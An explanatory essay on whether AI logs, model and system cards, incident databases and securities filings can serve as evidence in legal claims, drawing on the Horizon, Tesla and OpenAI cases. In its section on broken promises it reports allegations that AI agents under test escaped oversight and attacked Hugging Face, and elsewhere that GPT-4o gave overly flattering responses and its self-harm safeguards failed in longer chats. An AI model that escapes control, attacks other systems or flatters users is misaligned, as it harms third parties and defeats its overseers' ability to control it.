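*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) proposes a test for whether a record can answer a legal question. Some procedure must be able to work out the correct answer from what the record contains. The test covers yes-or-no questions about particular events, such as whether a human could have intervened.

One way to apply it is to imagine two histories that would leave exactly the same record. If the answer to a question is yes in one and no in the other, nobody can answer it reliably from the record alone. Suppose Marta's log had only three lines: the program scored the application at 02:14, user 17 opened it at 09:30, and the system sent the email at 09:31. She wants to know whether anyone with the power to overturn the rejection reviewed it. In one history, user 17 is a recruiter who read the CV and agreed with the score. In the other,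 user 17 is a technician fixing a display fault, and the email went out on a timer. Both would leave the same three lines, so Marta could not get her answer from this log.

According to Janssen, a record needs typing, which ties a recorded event to a legal category, and the relation between events on which the answer depends to avoid this. For Marta, typing would identify user 17 as a person with authority to overrule the software. The relation would show that this authority was valid at 09:30 and that the email depended on the review. Without the typing, the log shows that somebody approved the email, but not whether it was the recruiter. If the relation is missing, the log shows a recruiter looking at a screen, and the email might have gone out regardless.

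Janssen presents these features as necessary but not sufficient, since a record can have both and still be false. The test also leaves out discrimination, which is a pattern across many decisions and so can't be seen in any one person's log.

The criterion is close to true by definition, so its value depends on how often real logs fail it. Janssen plans to give three panels of experts the same cases, the first with a plain log, the second with a log that links events, and the third with a log that has both links and legal labels. If the first panel does as well as the third on questions about how events relate, the criterion is false or trivial in that setting. There are no results yet.

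An employer can record each user's role at the time of a decision for almost nothing. Courts seldom rely on a log alone, and without that record a staff list could still identify the person logged as user 17, who could testify about what she did. But this is unlikely to work after three years, because the list would have to survive and she would have to remember one application among thousands.

### Logs that are intact but incomplete

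Engineers can make a log tamper-evident. Each entry carries a short code that a function *H* calculates from the entry itself and the code before it:

code*ₙ* = *H*(entry*ₙ*, code*ₙ₋₁*)

If someone changes a log entry, its code changes, and so does every code after it. Anyone who kept a copy of a later code can detect the change.

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) points out that matching codes prove integrity, meaning that nobody altered what is in the log, but not completeness. If a manager phones the recruiter and tells her to drop Marta, the call never enters the log, and all the codes still match. Numbering the entries helps, because a log that runs 38, 39, 41 has an obvious gap. But numbering exposes a missing event only if the event passed through the recording system in the first place, so it would not reveal the phone call.

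An entry can also be wrong from the moment the system writes it, as the "2 years" in Marta's log was. To show that the program misreads dates, she would need the provider's records of the program's faults, and hundreds of people in Britain went to court without records of that kind.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

From 1999 the state-owned Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of them. When a branch held less money than Horizon recorded, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster and often prosecuted. Courts wrongly convicted hundreds of subpostmasters of stealing between 1999 and 2015, according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*. Horizon was conventional software with no machine learning.

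Suppose a customer pays in £2,000 and Horizon records the payment twice. Its accounts show £4,000 in the till, but the subpostmaster has only £2,000. The log is no defence, because its two entries could equally describe two real payments.

English law then made the entries hard to contest. Criminal courts presume that a computer worked correctly unless there is evidence that it did not. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) dates this rule back more than two decades. It replaced a 1984 provision that required whoever relied on a computer record to show that the machine had worked properly. One reason for the change was that most computers work most of the time and proving it in every case is expensive. According to the Expert Witness Institute (EWI), once somebody shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the side relying on the evidence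 must prove that it worked.

A subpostmaster had only her till and Horizon's figures, while the evidence of malfunction was in Fujitsu's error records. These included the Known Error Log, which, despite its name, was a collection of support engineers' notes on faults and workarounds. The Post Office resisted handing it over until 555 claimants sued together in the High Court. In December 2019 the judge, relying heavily on the error records, found that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts and that Fujitsu staff could change branch data remotely.

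In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, largely because the Post Office had not properly investigated or disclosed Horizon's faults, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute. Compensation has been slower. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) describes an adversarial claims process and reports that legal costs and litigation funders took much of what some claimants received. By October 2026 the compensation schemes had settled about 87 percent of claims and had cost more than £1.7 billion, according to *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026). Wrongly prosecuted postmasters have until summer 2027 to apply. The government has also announced an investigation into software that the Post Office used before Horizon. The Morning Star reports that a parliamentary committee has urged ministers to clear the remaining claims in one large scheme by the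 end of 2026 and has called on Fujitsu to make an interim payment immediately.

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. According to EWI, the ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates and to leave out data that a device merely records. The two will be hard to tell apart. A Horizon entry for a cash deposit looks like recorded data, but the program could create one when no deposit had been made. Similarly, "2 years" in an applicant's log looks copied from her CV but is the program's interpretation of it.

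The presumption that a computer was operating correctly has a further weakness when applied to AI. Probable Futures, a research project at Northumbria University, called it outdated in its response to the ministry because criminal courts now receive uncertain outputs from probabilistic models. A risk model may give an innocent person a high score even when it is working as its designers intended, so evidence that it operated correctly does not establish that the score was accurate.

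### What the AI Act requires

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require logs for high-risk systems, including most of those used in hiring, credit and welfare. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, has the current wording.

Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes in the system, and to monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer during operation. The listed purposes do not include helping a person contest a decision.

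The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a public place. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for hiring, credit or welfare, so a log that omits the threshold or the recruiter's role might well comply. Janssen observes that Article 12 does not on its face require typing or relations either, but sees a stronger basis for them in Article 14, which requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system and step in. If an employer's log does not show that anybody could have stopped Marta's rejection, the employer cannot use it as evidence that oversight was possible.

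Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. Both must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the records that financial services law already requires. If Marta's employer rents software that runs on the provider's servers, the provider may have most of her log, and she may not know who the provider is.

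An authority can obtain the logs from the provider with a reasoned request under Article 21, and must then treat them as confidential. The Act gives the affected person no equivalent right. Under the GDPR, she can ask the employer for a copy of her personal data, which should include her CV as the program read it and her score. The threshold and the system version are probably not data about her, so the copy may leave them out.

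The provider must also keep its technical documentation, which describes the system as a whole, for ten years after putting the system on the market. A company could therefore still have the complete design documents for version 4.2 nine years after deleting the only record of that version's decision about Marta.

### Six months of logs, three years to sue

Suppose that national law gives Marta three years from the rejection to sue, and that the employer keeps logs for the minimum period.

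| Date | Event | Months since the rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2028 | The software scores Marta and the employer rejects her | 0 |
| 3 September 2028 | The employer may delete the log | 6 |
| 10 January 2029 | A newspaper reports that the software misreads dates on CVs | 10 |
| 20 January 2029 | Marta asks for her data, and the log has gone | 10 |
| 3 March 2031 | Last day to sue | 36 |

She has 36 months to bring a claim, but for 30 of them she will normally have to prove it without the record she needs. Some claims, particularly discrimination claims in certain countries, have much shorter deadlines, and keeping the record for six months may be enough for those.

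Her lawyer could argue that the employer kept the log for too short a time. Six months is a minimum, and a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of a system that rejects job applicants should arguably last as long as applicants can challenge a rejection. This reading is sensible, but the legislators could have written it into the Act and did not. The employer would reply that data protection law requires it to delete personal data that it no longer needs.

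### The Tesla crash data

A fatal crash in Florida shows how long it can take claimants to get a log. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo using Autopilot, which controls speed and steering while the driver is supposed to stay attentive. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked vehicle and then Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died and he was badly injured.

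When a Tesla crashes, its computer compiles a "snapshot" of what the cameras and other systems recorded and sends it to the company. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes how Benavides Leon's family sued in April 2021 and began asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla produced camera footage and some log data but said it had never received the complete snapshot. It had searched its servers by the identification numbers of the car's computer and the trip, and found nothing.

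The car had kept its own copy. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, reports that the car marked that copy for deletion moments after uploading it, which is standard practice. But the Florida Highway Patrol still had the parts, and the plaintiffs obtained them in 2024. Using a forensic copy of the chip, a hacker who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart found the snapshot within minutes. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received the upload just after the crash. A Tesla engineer testified that somebody at the company had probably deleted the copy in its central database.

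That was five and a half years after the crash. If a rule like the AI Act's had been the only one protecting the data, Tesla could have deleted it in October 2019, 18 months before the family sued.

Judge Beth Bloom was not persuaded that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose or tried to destroy it. She called the failure negligent, refused to enter judgment against the company, and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of getting and testing the data. The penalty was mild, though the plaintiffs did have the data well before the trial. Without the second copy, they would have gone to trial with no snapshot. Marta's log exists only on a company's servers, so she will have no second copy.

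The jury saw a video that the plaintiffs had made from the snapshot. It showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At a steady 62 miles an hour, the car would cover those distances in roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the same data was "amazingly helpful" to the company because it showed that an attentive driver had time to react. The log could show whether the car had detected an obstacle, but the jury had to judge whether a car that detects one and does not stop is defective.

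In August 2025 the jury put 33 percent of the blame on Tesla and ordered it to pay US$243 million, of which US$200 million was punitive. It is unclear whether the snapshot decided the case. Tesla called the dispute about the data irrelevant, but a person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably affected the verdict significantly.

The payout is still uncertain because Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, after Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law firm, argues in a supporting brief that Florida law rules out punitive damages here because Tesla met industry standards and the jury found the driver 67 percent at fault. Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, reports that the Florida attorney general's office has made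 arguments to the court that overlap with those behind a failed state bill to limit the liability of companies that make such driving systems. The appeal was still pending when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce last updated its *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) page in July.

### The privacy objection

Keeping every log for three years would help claimants but create risks for other applicants and for recruiters. An employer that receives 20,000 applications a year would hold about 10,000 people's details at any time if it kept logs for six months, and 60,000 if it kept them for three years. If one applicant in a thousand disputed a rejection, it would be storing 60,000 CVs for 60 disputes. Hackers could steal the CVs, and the employer might be tempted to reuse them, for example to train its next model. The logs also record how fast each recruiter works and how often she disagrees with the software,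 which a manager could use against her.

One reply is to keep retention short and add a legal hold, an instruction to stop deleting anything relevant to a dispute. If Marta objects in the first six months, the employer freezes her log and deletes the others on schedule. This answers most of the objection but doesn't help people who find out late, like Marta in the timeline above, who was four months too late. It would help if the rejection email stated the deletion date and let her freeze the log with one click. It would also help to require a provider that discovers a fault, such as misread dates, to freeze the log of everyone the fault may have affected, including people who have not complained.

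The other reply is to give the affected person her log when the decision is made. Marta could then keep it for as long as she likes, even if the employer deletes its copy. The employer would keep only a code calculated from the file, like those in a tamper-evident log, so that a court could check that she had not edited hers. The employer might have to remove other candidates' details before giving her the log, and it may object to revealing the pass mark. But a pass mark reveals much less than the model's weights, and the Court of Justice has already told courts how to handle trade secrets in such disputes.

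This arrangement depends on people keeping an email for years, much as Australians needed old payslips to answer a Robodebt demand, and some people will never open the email. When a decision could make someone lose their home or income, such as a decision to stop a benefit, a longer retention period is probably worth the privacy risk.

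## Model cards and other documents about a whole system

Documents that describe a whole system usually last much longer than the log of a single decision, which may disappear after six months. Companies publish some of them on the day they release a model. The best known is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). The card would be a page or two accompanying a machine-learning model, stating its purpose, the uses it was unsuitable for, the data behind it and how well it worked.

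"Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommends that developers report results separately for groups such as women and men, because one overall figure can hide a group for which the model often fails. For example, a skin cancer detector that was right for 97 percent of 900 light-skinned patients and 77 percent of 100 dark-skinned patients would have an overall accuracy of 95 percent.

### Who writes what, and for whom

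A system card can cover a whole product as well as the model inside it. For ChatGPT, that could include the interface, filters and memory of earlier conversations. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea, on the grounds that risk arises in the whole system. Meta has published 22 system cards, most of them about how Facebook and Instagram rank what people see. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards for their main models, with long sections on safety tests. Google puts similar material in model cards and Microsoft in "Transparency Notes", so a document's title doesn't reliably show what it covers.

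| Document | What it describes | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | One model, its tests and its limits | Anyone, but developers are the main readers |
| System card | The model and the product around it | Anyone |
| Vendor fact sheet | A product or service that a company sells | Customers, and sometimes the public |
| Public register of algorithms | Systems that a government body uses | Anyone |
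| EU technical documentation | Design, training and testing in detail | Authorities, with a separate version for companies that build on the model |

Researchers at IBM modelled their proposed fact sheet on the declarations that suppliers in other industries sign to confirm that a product meets a standard. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first well-known city registers in 2020. A register is the only document in the table that centres on the deployer. Someone a welfare agency is investigating could learn from a register that the agency uses a risk model, but not whether the model flagged her. The British government's standard form for its own register also has a field for how people can appeal.

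Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request. Providers must also give companies that build on a model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. Most free, open-source models are exempt from both duties. Providers must publish only a summary of the training content, though they may also choose to publish a model card. If Marta's employer used hiring software built on such a model, the software company could get the documentation but Marta could not.

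### What current documents contain

In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compared published model cards with what people who write about AI ethics think the cards should contain. They analysed 26 ethics guidelines, three documentation frameworks, three earlier studies of model cards and ten actual cards, and sorted what they found into 43 requirements. Five of the ten cards came from a group the earlier studies had praised, and the other five belonged to models trending in early 2025 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

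The five praised cards together covered 13 of the 43 requirements, and the five trending ones covered 11. All ten described the quality of the data, training or results. None explained how to contest harmful output, get redress or bring a liability claim, or how the developers would notify people the model had harmed. Only one gave contact details for its developers. All three earlier studies found cards in which developers disclaimed some responsibility, but only one study found cards that invited users to report ethical concerns.

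Ten cards is a small sample, and they describe models for other developers to download. A developer who gives away a transcription model can't know who will use it on whom, so the lack of a complaints procedure in the card is not surprising. The omission is harder to excuse when the company runs the product itself and knows its users.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on, against 100 indicators. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points over that period and Meta's by 29. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

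Part of the fall comes from changes in how the index is measured. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers set stricter standards for several indicators and added new companies. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

That figure is of little use to a harmed person. It matters more to her that companies reveal very little about how people use their models and with what effect, because evidence of other victims would be in that information. Most companies do publish safety tests, but usually with too little detail for an outsider to repeat them. The index also found that companies selling mainly to businesses were considerably more open than those serving consumers. One likely reason is that a business customer can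 refuse to buy without documentation, while a person using a free chatbot has no such leverage.

### Working a card into a claim

Suppose that the software that read Marta's nine years of payroll experience as two came with a model card containing three statements:

- The program reads employment dates correctly in 97 percent of one-column CVs and 81 percent of two-column CVs.
- The provider will tell customers about any serious fault within 30 days.
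- Customers should not reject applicants without human review.

Marta's CV has two columns, and her log no longer exists. The first statement shows that the provider knew of the weakness, which matters in a negligence claim and may increase the damages. The second is a promise, and the provider broke it if it learned in April that the fault was much worse than its tests had shown but customers first read about it in a newspaper the following January. The provider made that promise to its customers, so the employer has a better contract claim than Marta. The third statement helps Marta against the employer, because if rejection emails went out automatically, the employer used the software in a way the provider had advised against.

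None of this shows that the program misread Marta's CV. On the card's figures, the chance is 19 percent, well short of more likely than not. The chance is higher given that she was rejected. Of 1,000 applicants with her experience and two-column CVs, the program would misread 190. If it rejected all of those and 10 percent of the 810 it read correctly, or 81, then 70 percent of the 271 rejected applicants would have had a misread CV. This argument is reasonable, but the 10 percent figure would have to come from the employer's records, and courts are often reluctant to decide one person's case on group statistics alone.

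### Lawsuits that quote the company

The clearest real example is the lawsuit that Adam Raine's parents filed against OpenAI in August 2025. Adam, who was 16, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* quotes the GPT-5 system card, which OpenAI had published on 7 August and which included results for GPT-4o, the older model Adam had used. In the category covering instructions for self-harm, GPT-4o had a perfect score when testers asked a single harmful question, but it scored 73.5 percent in conversations of several turns, failing about one time in four.

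The parents allege that OpenAI tested GPT-4o almost entirely with isolated questions, although it designed the model for long conversations, and that the perfect scores concealed the danger. The quotation gave them OpenAI's own figure before they had obtained any evidence through the court. It fits their failure-to-warn claim, because California holds manufacturers liable for not warning of dangers that were "known or knowable" at the time. If OpenAI could run the longer test in 2025, it could probably have run something similar before releasing GPT-4o in May 2024.

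The card is weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew. It came out four months after Adam died, and the figures alone do not establish when anyone at the company first saw the lower score. Testers may also choose harder conversations than most users have. A failure rate cannot prove what ChatGPT told Adam, so his parents depend on his chats, which they found by searching his devices. OpenAI has replied that the complaint used "selective portions" of the chats, and has given the court the transcripts under seal.

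Anyone quoting a company's documents also needs to check that they match the version of the system the harmed person used and the date they used it. The Raines' lawyers and the Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) both quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous." OpenAI wrote this in late April 2025 about an update it had released two weeks after Adam's death and had just withdrawn. The admission does not describe the version Adam used, though it may still suggest that the company knew how easily training could push the model towards flattery.

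No court seems to have ruled yet on what a system card proves, and the decisions so far are procedural. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in April to halt a separate suit over two deaths.

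#### Broken promises

States have relied more on the argument that OpenAI broke its public promises. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the complaints that eight state attorneys general filed in October 2026, mainly accusing OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety. Among other things, the attorneys general say OpenAI broke a pledge to spend a larger share of its computing power on safety research, and they cite its admissions about a July 2026 incident in which AI agents it was testing attacked Hugging Face.

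California sued over that incident in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, and that the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If so, even a state with legal power to demand evidence got little that wasn't already public.

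States can sue over a false statement in a system card more easily than victims can. A victim usually has to show that she relied on the statement, and very few users have read a system card. Attorneys general generally don't have to prove that any particular consumer relied on it, but they mostly ask for orders and penalties, which may stop a practice without compensating the people it hurt.

A promise is also harder to enforce when its wording is unclear. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework. According to Fortune (2026), a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, and so the law, by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that the framework required for high cyber risk. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to the safety report it had written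 for the same release, in which it had explained that the extra safeguards applied only if the model could also operate independently for long periods. The law would not have helped the Raines, because it concerns catastrophes and only the attorney general can seek penalties under it.

### When a warning protects its author

A company can also use its own model card as a defence. If it warned that a model gives unreliable medical advice, it can argue that a user who followed the advice took the risk. If it listed hiring as an unsuitable use, it can blame the employer who used the model for hiring. American courts have long accepted that a prescription drug manufacturer usually meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. An AI provider could argue by analogy that it only had to warn the deployer.

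This is a real danger for claimants, but they have good answers. One is that a warning has to reach the person at risk. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) describes advertisements that promoted ChatGPT for managing users' health without disclosing that it can be wrong. OpenAI can reply that it warns users in the chat window that ChatGPT can make mistakes. But that general statement is much weaker than a warning that the model's safeguards fail in about a quarter of certain test conversations. OpenAI published that figure in a technical document that few teenagers or parents would open.

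A warning also doesn't excuse a design that the company could reasonably have made safer. The Raines plead defective design separately from failure to warn. They argue that OpenAI could have made ChatGPT end conversations about suicide, since it could already cut off requests for copyrighted text. A list of unsuitable uses can even hurt the company, because it shows that the company foresaw those uses.

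The defence works best for a provider that warned a business clearly and had no practical way to control what the business did next. A successful defence does not necessarily hurt the victim, because the warning is also evidence against a business that ignored it.

I am more worried about what companies will leave out. The Raines took one of their best figures from OpenAI's comparison of the two tests, and they would not have had it if OpenAI had never run the longer test. Employers in New York likewise had reason to withhold bad bias audits. A duty to warn of "knowable" dangers reduces the incentive to avoid testing, because a company can be liable for a danger it chose not to look for. But the claimant needs an expert to show what a proper test would have found.

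### Prevention, and a list of things to ask for

The best argument for model cards is that deployers can read them before anyone gets hurt. If Marta's employer had read that the program misreads 19 percent of two-column CVs, it could have asked for one-column CVs or had a person check the dates, which would have been better for her than any later remedy. Sidhpurwala and colleagues, who work for the software company Red Hat, make this argument for system cards in general. A list of prohibited uses shows a buyer where it would take on extra liability, test results show where it needs human checks, and known weaknesses show what controls to add.

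The reasoning is sound, but it comes without measurements of how often buyers read the cards or change their plans because of them. It also assumes that the provider fully reports the system's weaknesses, and studies of current documents give little reason to expect that.

Cards are more reliably useful to lawyers and auditors, who can demand the material behind them. A party to a lawsuit normally has to describe the documents it wants, which is hard if it doesn't know what exists. From the GPT-5 system card alone, the Raines' lawyers could ask for:

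- the date on which OpenAI first tested GPT-4o with longer conversations
- the exact versions that it tested
- the conversations in which the model failed
- the messages in which staff discussed the results, and any changes they made

An auditor could start from the same list and then run the tests again.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues also propose giving each safety hazard in an AI system a public identification number, as security engineers already do for software vulnerabilities. This would give claimants a dated record of what the provider had learned. The subpostmasters had to go to the High Court to get the equivalent records of errors from Fujitsu. However, the proposal mainly aims to communicate flaws that the provider has fixed, and a claimant may need to know about those it has not fixed.

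### Disclosure as a route to fairness

Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, argue that nobody can set a fair outcome for a general-purpose model in advance. An impact ratio makes sense for a tool that selects applicants, but a general-purpose model may also summarise patient records and answer homework questions. They would instead have providers study how their training choices affect bias and disclose which deployers use their models. Deployers would disclose who their users are, what they use the system for and how it personalises its answers, and would test it before and after release.

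Of the six steps from harm to remedy, these proposals would help most with finding out who is answerable. When a product discriminates, the cause may be the original model or something the deployer changed, and each company can blame the other. A record of who supplied what to whom makes that harder. Tests across groups could also help show a legal wrong wherever disparate impact is still unlawful. The proposals would help much less with establishing the facts of one person's case, except that Raman and colleagues want the general method of personalisation to be public and the specifics to be available to each user. A woman who suspects that a chatbot suggests lower-paid jobs because it has stored her sex could then check what it stored. It would still be as hard as before for her to prove that she missed out on a job as a result, and to reach a court in time.

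The best argument for documents about a whole system concerns a harm that no single deployer can see. Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants. If their screening tools work independently, an applicant has about a one in a thousand chance (0.5¹⁰) of being rejected by all ten. If all ten use the same model and it gives her the same result each time, her chance is one in two. Each employer's own audit could look normal, and only somebody with the provider's customer list could find the pattern.

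There are reasonable objections to publishing such information. Customer lists can be commercially sensitive, and collecting data on users' identities could expose people such as non-citizens to surveillance. Federal agencies in the United States have had to list their uses of AI since a 2020 executive order, and they have struggled to do even that. Raman and colleagues would therefore allow companies to give some of the information only to auditors and regulators. They also accept that transparency may not prevent harm unless people can get redress. Under that restriction, the applicant whom ten employers rejected would still know nothing about the shared model, and her chance of a remedy would depend on a regulator noticing the pattern and having the power to act on it.

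## Incident databases and complaint systems

A regulator is more likely to notice that one model has rejected the same applicant at ten companies if somebody has collected reports of what went wrong. Some reports are in public databases, while companies send others privately to regulators. In a complaint system, the harmed person gives their own account and the company must answer it.

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) sorts 831 safety measures from 13 policy frameworks and puts incident reporting and user recourse in separate groups. Recourse lets an affected person report a problem, ask for an explanation and seek a remedy. Incident reporting shares what happened so that organisations can respond and improve, which a scheme can do well without helping anyone who was harmed.

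| Channel | Who files | Who reads | Does the victim hear back? | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public AI incident databases | Editors and volunteers, mostly from news stories | Anyone | No | Nothing |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider | A national authority | No | The provider must investigate and correct the fault |
| California's frontier AI law | Developers and members of the public | A state office, then lawmakers in summary | No | Nothing for the victim |
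| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers | The state | No | Nothing for the victim |
| US consumer finance complaints | The person harmed | The company and a federal agency | Yes | The company must reply, but need not put anything right |

### Databases built from news

The three main public collections are the AI Incident Database, the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository, and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The AI Incident Database accepts "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment", according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), so nobody has to prove the allegation first. The OECD monitor starts from clusters of news articles about the same event. AIAAIC's definition covers only an event that "becomes public", according to *Open Problems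 in AI Incident Governance* (2026).

All three databases therefore depend on publicity. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that such databases contain only what somebody has reported publicly or chosen to submit. If a letting agent's software confuses two women's rent records, the mistake is unlikely to make the news, and the women may never learn about it.

Undercounting also limits what the totals can show. *A pragmatic classification framework* argues that so many harms go unreported that even a database that counts some incidents twice probably gives a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm. But a minimum isn't enough to compare products. Suppose a database has 60 reports about a chatbot with 30 million users and 6 about one with 100,000 users. The rates are 2 and 60 reports per million users, so the chatbot with fewer reports has a much worse record. The database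 wouldn't show this because it doesn't include the number of users.

It is also hard to learn from these records what victims eventually got. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) used 9,705 news articles from the three collections to classify how organisations respond to incidents. It describes its results as covering responses visible in the media, so they would not include payments to victims that went unreported.

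### What companies tell investors

Like a system card, a securities filing can help a claimant prove that a company knew of a danger. Companies listed in the United States must describe their material risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares these filings with the incident databases.

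The researchers merged the records in the three databases into 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026 and identified each incident's provider and deployer. They then collected 18,229 filings from the 328 SEC-registered companies involved. They assigned one of 24 risk types, such as discrimination or false information, to each incident and to each passage in a filing that disclosed an AI risk. For each incident, they checked whether its risk type appeared in the company's filings when the incident began and again in the company's next regular filing. Only 1,901 incidents had filings both before and after.

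| Did the filings disclose that type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after it | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before it | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

The filings mentioned the type of risk involved in 67 percent of system failures, in which a system made errors, broke down or came under attack. They did so for only 2 percent of what the researchers call social system harms, meaning damage to public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. For example, Alphabet's filings already mentioned the kind of harm that occurred in November 2024 when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die. They did not mention the kind that occurred the same month when changes to Google's search cut traffic to independent Turkish media by 60 to 80 percent.

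Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7 percent) in their filings. Where they had already disclosed the type of risk, they usually left the passage unchanged after an incident or revised it only in general terms.

Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a harm in their filings once it can cost them money. People who suffer discrimination or a privacy breach can complain or sue, but the damage from disinformation is spread so widely that individuals rarely have a claim. On this account, the possibility of a remedy leads to disclosure, whereas the usual argument for transparency is that disclosure leads to remedies. The researchers can't confirm this explanation because they observed disclosures, not costs.

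#### How far to trust the figures

The finding that half of incidents were undisclosed is an average over a decade and is already out of date. The undisclosed share fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026, although disclosure of social system harms hardly improved. The figure also depends on matching incidents to 24 narrow risk types. With seven broad categories, the undisclosed share is 42 percent, and if a mention of any AI harm counts, it is 26 percent. The researchers call the undisclosed risk types "never disclosed", but they looked only at the filings in force when the incident began and at what came next.

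Language models did the coding. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled all the incidents and passages, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 independently labelled a sample of the incidents. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is how often two coders agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree on 94 percent of labels and would agree on 25 percent by chance, κ is 0.69/0.75, or 0.92. Opus reached 0.92 against a human coder on 100 incidents. The two models agreed well with each other on risk types (0.88 to 0.90) but less well on who had deployed the system (0.66 to 0.84), which helps determine whose filings to search. Two models from the same company may also make the same errors, so the human check is better evidence, though it covers only about 1 percent of the incidents.

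Some of the matches could be due to chance, since a company that lists many risks will match many incidents. To test this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year, 1,000 times. By chance, 54 percent of system failures and 29 percent of social system harms would have been of a type already in the filings. The real figures were 62 and 1 percent, so chance alone does not explain the gap between the two kinds of harm.

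The study leaves out companies without SEC filings, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. A match is also not the same as a proper warning, because almost half of the matches the researchers judged valid rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Tesla had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 93 percent of its incidents, which would help a claimant show that the company foresaw accidents with its driver-assistance features. A statement that a company's AI may be inaccurate would prove much less about why a program misreads dates.

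### Reports that go to a regulator

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to a national market surveillance authority, normally within 15 days of learning of them. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a hiring tool that discriminates could qualify. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the main aims are an early warning system and clear accountability for providers. The duty will have little effect before December 2027, when the postponed rules on high-risk systems start to apply.

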